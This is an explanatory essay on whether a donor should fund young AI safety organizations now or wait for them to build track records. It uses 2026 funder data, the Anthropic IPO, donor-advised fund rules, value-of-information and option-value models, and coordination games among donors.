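# Whether to Wait for AI Safety Organizations to Build Track Records Before Donating

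## The donor's choice and who funds AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits, university groups and small firms that depend on donations, many of them only a few years old. A new organization needs money before it has much of a track record. A donor who waits will know more, but the organization may close in the meantime.

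Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give to AI safety. Two researchers started a group a year ago. It has one published paper and $200,000 in the bank, and it spends $25,000 a month. An older organization has years of results and several large funders. The donor can give to either one today, or hold the money for a year and then reconsider.

Next year, the donor would look at each group's *track record*, the observable results of its past work, such as papers that other researchers built on or tools that companies adopted. The donor uses these results to infer how good the group's future work will be, and may overestimate or underestimate it. The *evaluation error* is the gap between how good the donor thinks a group is and how good it is, and it can be very large when the donor has only one paper to go on. The young group's *runway*, how long it can operate on the money it has, is eight months.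 It has operated so far on *seed funding*, the first money an organization receives, before it has results of its own. The *value of information* is how much better the donor's decision can be expected to turn out if it comes after the extra year of evidence. Decision theory has a formula for this value, which is zero if the donor would make the same gift whatever the year turned up.

The argument for waiting is that nobody knows much about the young group yet. In a year it will have existed for twice as long, and it may have published a second paper or had a project fail. Other funders will have looked at it too. Meanwhile, the donor can earn a return on the $100,000 and still give it to any group later, whereas a gift to the wrong group can't be recovered. Large funders do learn from results over time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker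 at the foundation Coefficient Giving, credits part of the foundation's skill to more than a decade of watching what its grants did or failed to do.

The group has eight months of funding left, so a donor who waits a year will find no group to evaluate unless someone else pays. Evidence also costs money to produce, and *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, an essay in the dispute over how much donors should give before 2030, argues that more giving now means more past grants to evaluate and learn from. If AI that can transform the world arrives within a few years, waiting a year also uses up much of the time in which safety research could help.

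### Who pays for AI safety in late 2026

Whether the young group survives the donor's year of waiting depends on who else might fund it. The fullest public list of potential funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where projects post public funding proposals. Manifund last updated it on November 1. The final column summarizes the bulletin's information for applicants.

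| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for a group without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Calls for proposals in some areas; a call for founders |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | None open; finds its own grantees |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | None |
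| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Open applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | No application form |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | None open |
| BlueDot Impact | about $10,000 | $11m | Open; aimed at new projects and individuals |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Open; any career stage |
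| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Open |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Open; early-stage grants |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because some funders give to others on the list. Coefficient Giving's own count is narrower, covering technical safety, security and the training of new people. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the total at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

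The field depends heavily on one couple for funding. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Moskovitz is also contributing $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. He is also one of the funders of Lightcone Commons.

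For a group without a track record, the last column matters more than the totals. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million between them in 2026, or about 8 percent of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives part of its share as speculation grants, which individual advisers approve quickly from their own budgets. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a standard first place for untested applicants to apply, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had not yet published a grant by November. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization, has taken over some of that role with 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all made in 2026. Untested applicants still seek far more money than is available. When the new initiative grantmaking.ai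 offered $1 million in the summer of 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33 projects at about $30,000 each.

Large funders back new organizations, though usually ones they have sought out. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders that offers awards from $200,000 to $200 million or more. It had recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute, twelve days after the first conversation. Both men had track records even though their institutions were new. The two researchers in the example have one paper between them, so they cannot rely on their reputations in the same way.

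### The Anthropic money

A donor who waits until December 2027 to decide will face a different market for donations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026 and began trading the next day at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three streams of charitable money that depend on those shares.

The company has put 5 percent of its stock, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund but has not announced a timetable for paying it out. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion more in company matches. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, $112 billion at the offering price. The company's stock market filing describes these founder pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions"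 of intent, with amounts, timing and recipients undecided. The sums also change with the share price. The combined estimate for the fund, employee pledges and matches fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within three trading sessions.

Little of this can move yet. Most holders may not sell their shares during a lock-up of up to 180 days, which runs to mid-May 2027 unless first-quarter results end it sooner. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though part of their stock may be released at about the same time as the employees'. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. So for about the next five months the field will rely mostly on its existing funders, and after that a great deal more money may arrive.

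Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and gives away half his income, worked out what such a change means for a small donor in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose other people will give $1 million to a cause this year and $10 million next year, and the donor has $200,000. Moving half of that from next year to this year raises this year's funding by 9 percent, while leaving it for next year would raise next year's by only 1 percent. When Kaufman wrote this, a prediction market put the median date of the listing at June 2027, and the valuation under discussion was $300 billion. The listing came seven months earlier than that median date, at five times that valuation.

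His arithmetic holds only if the new money goes to the groups the donor cares about, which is doubtful for much of it. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic expects to keep much of its AI safety research inside the company and intends the Public Benefit Fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including work on AI's effects on jobs. The employees seem a more likely source of funding for those groups. Some have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and has long counted AI safety among its causes. But global health and animal welfare charities are also seeking donations from them.

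Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than every funder in the table expects to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving cites this prospect as a reason to donate soon. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

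### A small donor is in a different position from a foundation

A gift of $100,000 is about a ten-thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give this year. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory with a long list of results, is expected to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, and $100,000 would cover about one day of that. For the young group in the example, the same gift would extend its funding from eight months to twelve. A small donor can affect whether an organization survives, but mainly among organizations with little record to judge.

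Foundations have staff to evaluate grantees and see private information that outsiders never get, but their staff have little time for each grant. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is more than $15,000 an hour, so a $100,000 grant would get less than seven hours of attention. A private donor can spend several weekends on the same decision and may know the researchers personally, but lacks the foundation's private information and its experience of comparing hundreds of applicants.

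The shortage of hours is also one reason a funding gap is weak evidence against a group. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, someone who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five established organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still had gaps. Muehlhauser answered that a group may be trying to diversify its funders, may have extra projects that are good but fall below the foundation's bar, may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or may be waiting in the queue. Only one of those reasons is a judgement on the quality of the work, so a small donor who reads a gap as a rejection will pass over some good groups.

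Small donors can also let someone else evaluate organizations for them, although many of these options have a minimum. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, opens its private funds to people giving over $100,000. Lightcone Commons requires only a reasonable chance that the donor will distribute $50,000 in the coming round. The Transformative AI Fund and Manifund both take donations. As a rule of thumb, *Most donors get risk wrong* suggests putting 70 percent into low-risk, evidence-backed giving, 20 to 30 percent into funds that make enough risky grants to survive many failures, and at most 10 percent into direct bets. Under that split, the young group would get at most $10,000, which is less than two weeks of its spending.

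### Holding the money in a donor-advised fund

An American donor who decides to wait can put the money in a donor-advised fund, which the IRS, the US tax agency, defines as an account made up of the donor's contributions and held by a charity called the sponsoring organization. The sponsor legally controls the money once it arrives, but the donor can advise on how to invest it and which charities should receive it. The donor can deduct the whole contribution in the year of the transfer and recommend grants in later years, although the sponsor must remain free to refuse them, according to IRS testimony on charitable giving. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* notes that these funds are practical for people who give too little to justify a private foundation. The average account held $91,611 in 2024, according to figures that TaxProf Blog reproduces, so the donor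 in the example is quite typical.

This lets a donor who is waiting on a track record meet the tax deadline before choosing a grantee. The donor can still change the recipient after the transfer but cannot take the money back.

The rules also fit young organizations badly. *IRS Proposes Regulations for Excise Taxes on Taxable Distributions* (2023), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the tax code puts an excise tax on distributions from these funds to individuals. The code also taxes certain other distributions unless the sponsor exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means checking and reporting how the recipient uses the money. The funds therefore can't directly support an independent researcher with no institution, and they may find it hard to pay a new group that has not yet registered as a charity. The Treasury proposed more detailed rules in November 2023, which the Council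 on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* page still listed as a proposal in May 2026.

Donor-advised funds also don't force a decision, since they have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes notes when discussing the Anthropic employees. Across all such funds, grants in 2024 came to 25.3 percent of assets, but that average is a poor guide to any single account. A donor who plans to reconsider in a year has to set the date, because neither the sponsor nor the tax code imposes one.

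## How much a track record is worth to a single donor

The standard formula for the value of information goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". Howard imagined a construction company competing for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much the company should pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid. With the spy's information, the company can choose the most profitable bid for each possible rival bid, instead of having to choose one bid that does best on average across all of them. The company should pay at most the difference between the expected profits with and without the spy.

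For the donor, the track record takes the place of the spy's report, and the choice of grantee takes the place of the bid:

value of information = E[ max over gifts of E(good done | record) ] − max over gifts of E(good done)

E is a probability-weighted average, and "max over gifts" means the donor picks the gift with the highest expected good. In the first term the donor picks after seeing the record, and in the second the donor picks today. The difference can't be negative, because the donor can ignore a record that turns out to be useless.

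### A worked example

Suppose the $100,000 would do 10 units of good if the group of two researchers is strong and none if it is weak. The older organization would reliably do 4 units of good with the same money. The donor thinks the young group has a 0.3 chance of being strong, so a gift to it today would do 3 units in expectation. A donor who had to choose now would give to the older organization.

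Over the next year the young group may have a visible success, such as a method that another laboratory adopts. A good group has one with probability 0.7, and a weak group has one by luck with probability 0.3. If the group starts with a 0.3 chance of being good, the overall chance of a success is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Good groups account for 0.21 of that 0.42, so by Bayes' rule a success raises the chance that the group is good to 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. A year without a success lowers it to 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.16.

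If the young group has a success, a gift to it produces 5 units in expectation, so the donor switches to it. If it has none, a gift to it produces only 1.6, so the donor stays with the older organization, where a gift produces 4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.42 × 5 + 0.58 × 4 = 4.42 units, compared with 4 for giving now, so the track record is worth 0.42 units.

That is a modest gain. If the year showed for certain whether the group was good, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 units. A real record adds less than a quarter as much as perfect information would, because half of the groups with a success are weak and three in ten good groups have nothing to show after a year. In Howard's terms, the donor should pay at most 9.5 percent of the budget, or $9,500, for the record, since the remaining 90.5 percent would then achieve the same 4 units as the whole budget does today.

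The result depends heavily on what the donor thinks of the group to begin with.

| Chance the group is good, as seen today | Expected good of the best gift today | Chance it is good after a success | Chance it is good after no success | Expected good with the record | Worth of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 (older organization) | 0.21 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 (older organization) | 0.50 | 0.16 | 4.42 | 0.42 |
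| 0.4 | 4 (either) | 0.61 | 0.22 | 4.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 5 (young group) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 5.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 7 (young group) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 7 | 0 |

If the donor's starting chance for the group is 0.1, the record is worth nothing. A success would raise that chance only to 0.21, and a gift to the group would still do about 2 units of good against the older organization's 4, so the donor would choose the older organization either way. At 0.7 the record is also worth nothing, because the donor would fund the group even after a year with no success. The record has some value only if the starting chance is between about 0.22 and 0.61, and it is worth most at 0.4, where the two options look equally good to the donor today.

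Trial results have changed decisions in both directions at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly in global health. Dan Brown, one of its program officers, describes two examples in *How does research affect philanthropy?* A $4 million trial across 167 clinics tested New Incentives, a program in Nigeria that pays cash to encourage vaccination. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. GiveWell also contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, a program meant to encourage seasonal migration. That trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and a rise of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. The results roughly halved the program's estimated cost-effectiveness, which put it below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have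 directed $5 million a year to the program.

The 0.1 row also has a real example. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates the value of knowing the true cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, when dividing money among GiveWell's charities. It found that this knowledge would be worth very little unless the funding at stake ran into the trillions.

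### How informative the record is, and how much money it guides

The 0.7 and 0.3 in the example are guesses, and the result may not hold if they are wrong. Suppose good groups succeed with probability 0.6 and weak ones with probability 0.4, which is plausible if "success" just means getting a paper into a conference. A success then raises the chance that the group is good from 0.3 to only 0.39, just short of the 0.4 the donor needs, so the record is worth nothing. Two years of evidence would be worth something, because two successes in a row raise the chance to 0.49, but the gain is only 0.2 units and the donor has to wait twice as long. Before deciding to wait, a donor should be able to name something the group might do in the time available that would change the gift. A general plan to see how the group gets on probably isn't specific enough.

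The amount of money at stake also matters. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* compares two coffee drinkers. Someone who will buy a coffee every day for a year benefits from first trying all five shops near the office, while someone in town for a weekend conference probably shouldn't bother.

Brown's slides show how a large funder applies the same formula to a research grant. A study costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of a result good enough to move $10 million a year into the program for ten years. GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of what cash transfers achieve. If the result is good, the money would do 11 times as much as cash instead of 10 times as much. The study therefore has a 30 percent chance of slightly improving the use of $100 million. After discounting for time, the study comes out at 12 times cash, which is better than spending the $2 million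 on the programs directly.

GiveWell can pay for evidence on a large scale. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) put its spending on new randomized trials at around $10 million a year, and GiveWell (2026) counts 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million together, made specifically to improve later funding decisions. At the odds in the example, a donor with $100,000 can justify spending $9,500 on evidence, which won't pay for much of a study, while a funder with $100 million could justify $9.5 million. So a small donor mostly has to rely on whatever evidence emerges while others fund the work.

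### Irreversible gifts and option value

A donor has reason to wait only because they can't take their money back from a disappointing group and give it to another. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open when the alternative can't be undone, and economists first worked it out for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its expected net benefit, and so justify restricting it.

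Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and between the periods learns what each use is worth. Development can't be undone, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if the land was preserved in the first. The option value is the expected value of choosing the better use after learning what each is worth, minus the expected value of the use that looks better on average beforehand. This has the same form as the formula for the track record, and as Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), it is the value of information to a planner who has not yet committed. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, left out the option value by using only the average value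 of future benefits.

The other classic treatment comes from business investment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it widely known in a 1994 book. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) uses the example of a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10 percent, building the factory now has a net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net value of $386. The option to wait is therefore worth $86, even though the firm loses the first year's sales by waiting.

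Pindyck's example also shows when waiting is a mistake. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income it would lose by waiting outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. And if the firm must build today or never, the option to wait is worth nothing and it should build. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make a similar point about land in *Quasi-Option Value*. They note that irreversibility counts against development, but that Arrow and Fisher never held that it was enough to rule development out.

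The donor's position differs from the land planner's because an unfunded group may not exist next year, whereas preserved land will. Holding the money lets the donor give to the older organization later but may rule out giving to the young group, so waiting and giving now are both partly irreversible.

### If the group may close while the donor waits

Let *s* be the chance that the young group survives the year without the donor's money. Let *d* be the *retained value*, which is the good a budget does if given after the wait, as a fraction of what it would do now with the same knowledge, counting investment returns. If the money earns 5 percent over the year while each dollar comes to do 10 percent less good, *d* is 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945. If the group closes, the donor gives to the older organization. Waiting is then worth

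d × [ s × 4.42 + (1 − s) × 4 ]

and the donor should wait only if this comes to more than 4.

Waiting is the better choice only if *d* exceeds 0.905 when the group is certain to survive, or 0.95 when it has a 50% chance of surviving. So the donor whose retained value is 0.945 should wait in the first case and give now in the second. People in the field disagree about how much value a donation loses when it is delayed by a year, and the disagreement matters with margins this small. The young group has eight months of money, so *s* is roughly the chance that another funder supports it before August 2027, and the other funders may be waiting too.

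Option value has two versions, one from land economics and one from business investment, and they can give different answers here. Fisher thought they were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate replied in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005) that his proof was flawed. Traeger explains the difference in *What's the Option?* (2013). The land version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while the investment version measures how much better off that person is for being able to wait at all.

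If *d* = 0.9 and the group is certain to survive, a donor who waits and learns gets 0.9 × 4.42 = 3.98 units, while a donor who waits and learns nothing gets 3.6. The difference, 0.38, is the option value under the land version. But giving today achieves 4 units, more than waiting does in either case, so the option value is zero under the investment version. Waiting can therefore be a mistake even when another year would be informative.

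Now suppose the donor waited, and the group survived and had its success. The donor puts the chance that the group is good at 0.5 and is deciding whether to wait for a second success. A gift to the group now does 5 units of good. Another year's record would raise that to 5.5, as in the table, but if the group closes in the meantime, the donor's fallback does only 4. Even if delay doesn't reduce the good a gift does, waiting is better than giving now only if the group's chance of surviving the year, *s*, exceeds two thirds. If delay reduces that good by 5 percent, *s* has to exceed 0.84.

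Closure did much less damage at 0.3, where the donor was going to fund the older organization anyway and lost only the chance to change course, than at 0.5, where the donor lost the chance to make the best gift available. So waiting for proof suits a donor who doubts the group better than one who already believes in it, even though the believer has more reason to keep watching it.

### Giving a tenth of the budget now

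So far the donor has learned about the group without doing anything, which economists call *exogenous learning*. *Endogenous learning* is what a donor learns only because their own gift made something happen. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an exploratory oil well, which is a small amount of development and may be the only way to find out whether there is oil. They write that this kind of learning strengthens the case for doing some development now. They doubted that it applied to most decisions about land, because planners usually want to know the value of preserving the land, and a research program can find that out without developing it. Endogenous learning is a better fit for a group that may close without the donor's money.

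Suppose the donor gives 10 percent of the budget to the young group as a pilot, and this is enough to keep it alive and produce the year's record. The other 90 percent goes wherever the record points. If delay costs nothing, the plan is worth

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4.42 = 4.278

which beats giving everything to the older organization today. It also beats waiting whenever the group's chance of surviving unfunded is below about 0.66. Compared with free information, the pilot costs the donor 0.142 units, mostly because a tenth of the money goes to a group that looks slightly worse than the alternative. Delay hurts this plan too, since most of the money still waits a year, and *d* has to stay above 0.93 for it to beat giving now.

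At 0.5 the pilot looks even better, because the donor gives up nothing by funding a group they would have funded anyway. The plan is worth 5.45. If delay does no harm, waiting beats the plan only when the group is at least 97 percent likely to survive without funding.

The weak point is the assumption that a tenth of the budget is enough, because the young group would need the whole $100,000 to get through the donor's year. With the numbers above, a pilot beats giving everything to the older organization only if it uses less than about 30 percent of the budget, so a donor would need a budget of around $340,000 to justify being this group's only funder for the year. A smaller donor could look for a cheaper group or share the cost with others.

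A pilot might also improve the group's chances without securing its survival. If the group has a 0.5 chance of surviving unfunded, a 10 percent pilot has to raise that chance to at least 0.82 to do better than waiting. On these numbers, a token gift to a group that needs much more is worse than no gift.

The economists ran into the same difficulty. One early model of endogenous learning assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the practical conclusions depend on how much development is needed to get the information. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) instead let the chance of learning something rise with the amount of development, much as a deeper well is more likely to show whether there is oil. They call the extra value of learning by acting the "testing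 value", and find that it often favors developing part of the land, whereas considering only the value of waiting always leads to developing all of it or none. A donor would therefore estimate how much money the group needs to finish something informative, and give about that much. Some funders of AI safety do pay in stages like this.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every dollar given to an organization does the same good, which is why the donor never splits the budget except to gain information. In practice, each extra dollar does less good as an organization's funding grows. Large funders may give the older organization so much that another $100,000 does only 2 units of good there. The young group, at 3 units, would then be the better choice today. Waiting would be worth 3.26 units if the young group survived and 2 if it closed, so even if delay did not reduce the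 good a gift does, the chance of survival *s* would have to exceed 0.79 for waiting to be better. A donor who expects the established organizations to have plenty of money therefore has less reason to wait.

Weak groups in the model do nothing, but a real one might do harm, for instance by publishing work that mostly helps developers build more powerful systems faster. Suppose a gift to a weak group does −5 units instead of 0. The young group then has to be at least 0.6 likely to be good before it is a better choice than the older organization. If its starting chance is 0.3, a single success no longer raises that chance to 0.6, so the record loses all its value. If its starting chance is 0.5, the donor no longer wants to fund the group today, and the value of the record rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The possibility of harm is a good reason to hold money back from a group the donor would otherwise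 have funded on a hunch.

In the model, survival also doesn't depend on quality. If other funders can tell good groups from weak ones, even roughly, the groups still open next year will be better than average. Suppose a group has a 0.3 chance of being good, and that without the donor's money good groups survive with probability 0.75 and weak ones with probability 0.4. Overall survival is still about 0.5, but waiting is now worth 4.61 instead of 4.21, and it beats giving now as long as *d* exceeds 0.87. This is probably the strongest argument for letting others give first, and it depends on how good their judgement is.

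The model covers one gift to one group, but a group's results often help donors make decisions about other groups too. A *research agenda* is a line of work, often pursued by several organizations, that rests on one idea of how to make AI safer. If the young group shows that its idea works, the donor learns something about every other group on the same agenda, and can fund one of them if the young group has closed. Information can also apply more broadly, as it did when GiveWell surveyed the people its programs serve about what they value. In 2019, GiveWell counted averting a young child's death as worth 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. After the survey, it used 100 instead of 47, and that figure affects every comparison between a health program and one that raises incomes.

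The same reasoning applies to someone who gives every year. Suppose the donor will have another $100,000 every year after this one, and that the young group produces a record only if the donor funds it. Giving it all of this year's budget achieves 3 units instead of 4, a loss of 1. Each later budget that the record guides then achieves 0.42 units more, so if nothing is lost by delay, the total gain exceeds the loss by the third such budget.

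## What happens when many donors wait for one another

A donor who waits for a track record relies on somebody else to pay for the work behind it. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give*, a study of whether philanthropists should invest their money and donate it later, bases much of its case for waiting on exogenous learning, which a donor can benefit from without giving anything. Examples include scientific advances, moral progress, and programs that other people with similar aims invent and try out. Endogenous learning, such as the results of an experiment the donor pays for, can be a reason to give now instead.

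In the discussion under the study, a reader asked why someone who expects such valuable insights doesn't pay for them now. Founders Pledge replied that some insights have to come before others and that a young research field can use only so much money. It added that someone else may pay for the insights anyway, possibly someone who wouldn't otherwise have given to anything as useful.

That last answer works for a single donor, but if every donor waits for a young AI safety group to build a track record, the group closes before it has one. Founders Pledge limits its advice to individual donors and warns that the advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million, because at that size one donor's timing starts to affect giving worldwide. But a thousand donors with $100,000 each also control $100 million, and if they all follow the same advice, the effect is much the same.

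Donors also learn some things only by giving. Another commenter noted that a donor may know less than the experts in a field, and that giving can help close the gap. A donor to the young group would probably get calls and drafts from the two researchers, while one who waits would see only the published papers.

### A game with several donors

In the worked example, a pilot costing a tenth of the budget raised the good a donor could expect to do from 4 units to 4.278, a gain of 0.278. A donor who saw the same record without paying for the pilot gained 0.42. Now suppose that several identical donors each hold $100,000. One pilot is enough to keep the group open and produce a record that every donor can see. If nobody pays for a pilot, the group closes, and all the donors give to the older organization and gain 0. For now, each donor counts only the good that their own money does, and delay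 does not reduce the good a donation does.

A donor who knew that nobody else would pay would pay, since 0.278 is better than 0. A donor who knew that somebody else would pay would watch. So the best outcome is for exactly one donor to pay, but identical donors who don't talk to each other have no way to settle which one. Game theorists usually look in such cases for a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every donor pays with the same probability and none could do better by changing it. Let *q* be the chance that any given donor waits, and *N* the number of donors. Watching gains 0.42 only if at least one of the other *N* − 1 donors pays, and in equilibrium it has to be exactly as good as paying:

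0.42 × (1 − q^(N−1)) = 0.278

This gives *q*^(N−1) = 0.142 / 0.42, or about 0.338. The chance that no donor pays is *q*^N. With two donors, *q* is 0.338 and that chance is 0.338², or 11 percent. With ten donors, *q* rises to 0.887 and the chance rises to 30 percent.

| Donors | Chance that a given donor pays | Chance that nobody pays | Chance that nobody pays if each donor counts the good done by all |
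|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 11% | 3% |
| 3 | 42% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 24% | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.3% |

For any one donor, the chance that none of the others pays is 34 percent, however many others there are. If it were lower, waiting would be better than paying, and donors would pay less often until it rose back to 34 percent. Each donor is also less likely to pay when there are more of them, so a young group with a hundred interested donors is more likely to go unfunded than one with two.

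On average each donor gains 0.278 units, exactly what they would have gained by paying for the pilot themselves, so the chance to watch for free is worth nothing to them. If ten donors could agree that one of them would pay, they would gain 4.06 units between them instead of 2.78. If waiting a year reduces the good a gift does by 5 percent, the chance that none of the ten pays falls slightly, to 26 percent, but when that happens each donor does 0.2 units less good than by giving to the older organization at once.

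The last column of the table instead assumes that donors care about how AI turns out, not about whose money helped. Each donor should then also count the 0.42 units that every other donor gains from the record, so the condition becomes q^(N−1) × 0.42N = 0.142. More donors now make the pilot more valuable because its result guides more money, and with ten donors the chance that nobody pays is only 2 percent. Donors could probably fix most of the remaining coordination failure with a few emails.

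### Learning from what other donors do

The donors in this game learn from the young group's results, but a donor can also learn from other donors' decisions. Chamley and Gale (1994) studied this case in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. In their model, some players have an investment opportunity, and each player knows only whether they have one themselves. The more players have one, the better the investment is likely to be. Players with an opportunity can invest now, or wait and see how many others invest. Nobody's investment changes anyone else's return, so the only reason to wait is to learn.

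Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, contain an example of this kind that carries over to two donors. Suppose both have privately looked into a research agenda that has a 0.5 chance of being sound. Each donor has a 0.7 chance of being impressed if it is sound and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. A gift does 1 unit of good if the agenda is sound and none otherwise, and the same money would do 0.6 units elsewhere. An impressed donor puts the chance that the agenda is sound at 0.7, so a gift to it is expected to do 0.1 units more good than one elsewhere. If both donors are impressed, the chance is 0.84, but if only one is, it is 0.5 and neither should give to it.

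If waiting a round to see what the other donor does reduces the gain by 10 percent, an impressed donor gives at once with probability 0.78. So when both are impressed, there is a 5 percent chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's waiting as a bad sign and lowers the chance that the agenda is sound from 0.70 to 0.58, just under the 0.6 they need to give. Neither ever gives, although both would have given if they had shared their impressions. If waiting reduced the gain by more than about 30 percent, both would have given at once.

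As in the pilot game, the losses from delay cancel out everything the players could have gained by watching each other. Chamley and Gale also found that once there are many players, adding more doesn't speed up investment and only increases the number who delay. In the limit, there is a period of low investment, followed by either a surge or a collapse. According to the lecture notes, when there are many players and they lose little by waiting, they almost never invest in something bad but sometimes abandon something good.

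### Paying for experiments year after year

Donors usually give more than once, and one result rarely settles whether an agenda is sound. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit problem to several players. Each player repeatedly chooses between a safe arm with a known payoff and a risky arm of unknown quality, and can learn about the risky arm only if somebody pulls it. Everyone sees the results, so each player is tempted to let the others experiment, which the paper calls the free-rider effect. It also describes an encouragement effect that works against this. If others are likely to experiment in the future, a player has a reason to experiment more now, because doing so brings forward the information those others will produce.

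Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a simpler version in which a bad risky arm never pays anything, so one success proves that the arm is good. As long as no success comes, the players grow more pessimistic, and at some point they give up. If *N* players cooperate, they should stop when the chance that the arm is good falls to

p = μs / [ (μ + N)(g − s) + μs ]

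Here *s* is the yearly payoff of the safe arm, and *g* is the average yearly payoff of a good risky arm. μ is the players' yearly discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm produces successes for one player.

Suppose a donor's money does 4 units of good a year at the older organization and 10 on a sound agenda. One donor's money would produce a breakthrough on a sound agenda every two years on average. The donors discount the future at 50 percent a year, as someone might who expects transformative AI within a few years, so μ is 1. They initially believe there is a 0.4 chance that the agenda is sound. A donor acting alone would stop funding it when that chance fell to 0.25, after 1.4 years without a breakthrough. Ten donors acting together would continue until the chance was below 0.06, which takes 4.8 donor-years of funding.

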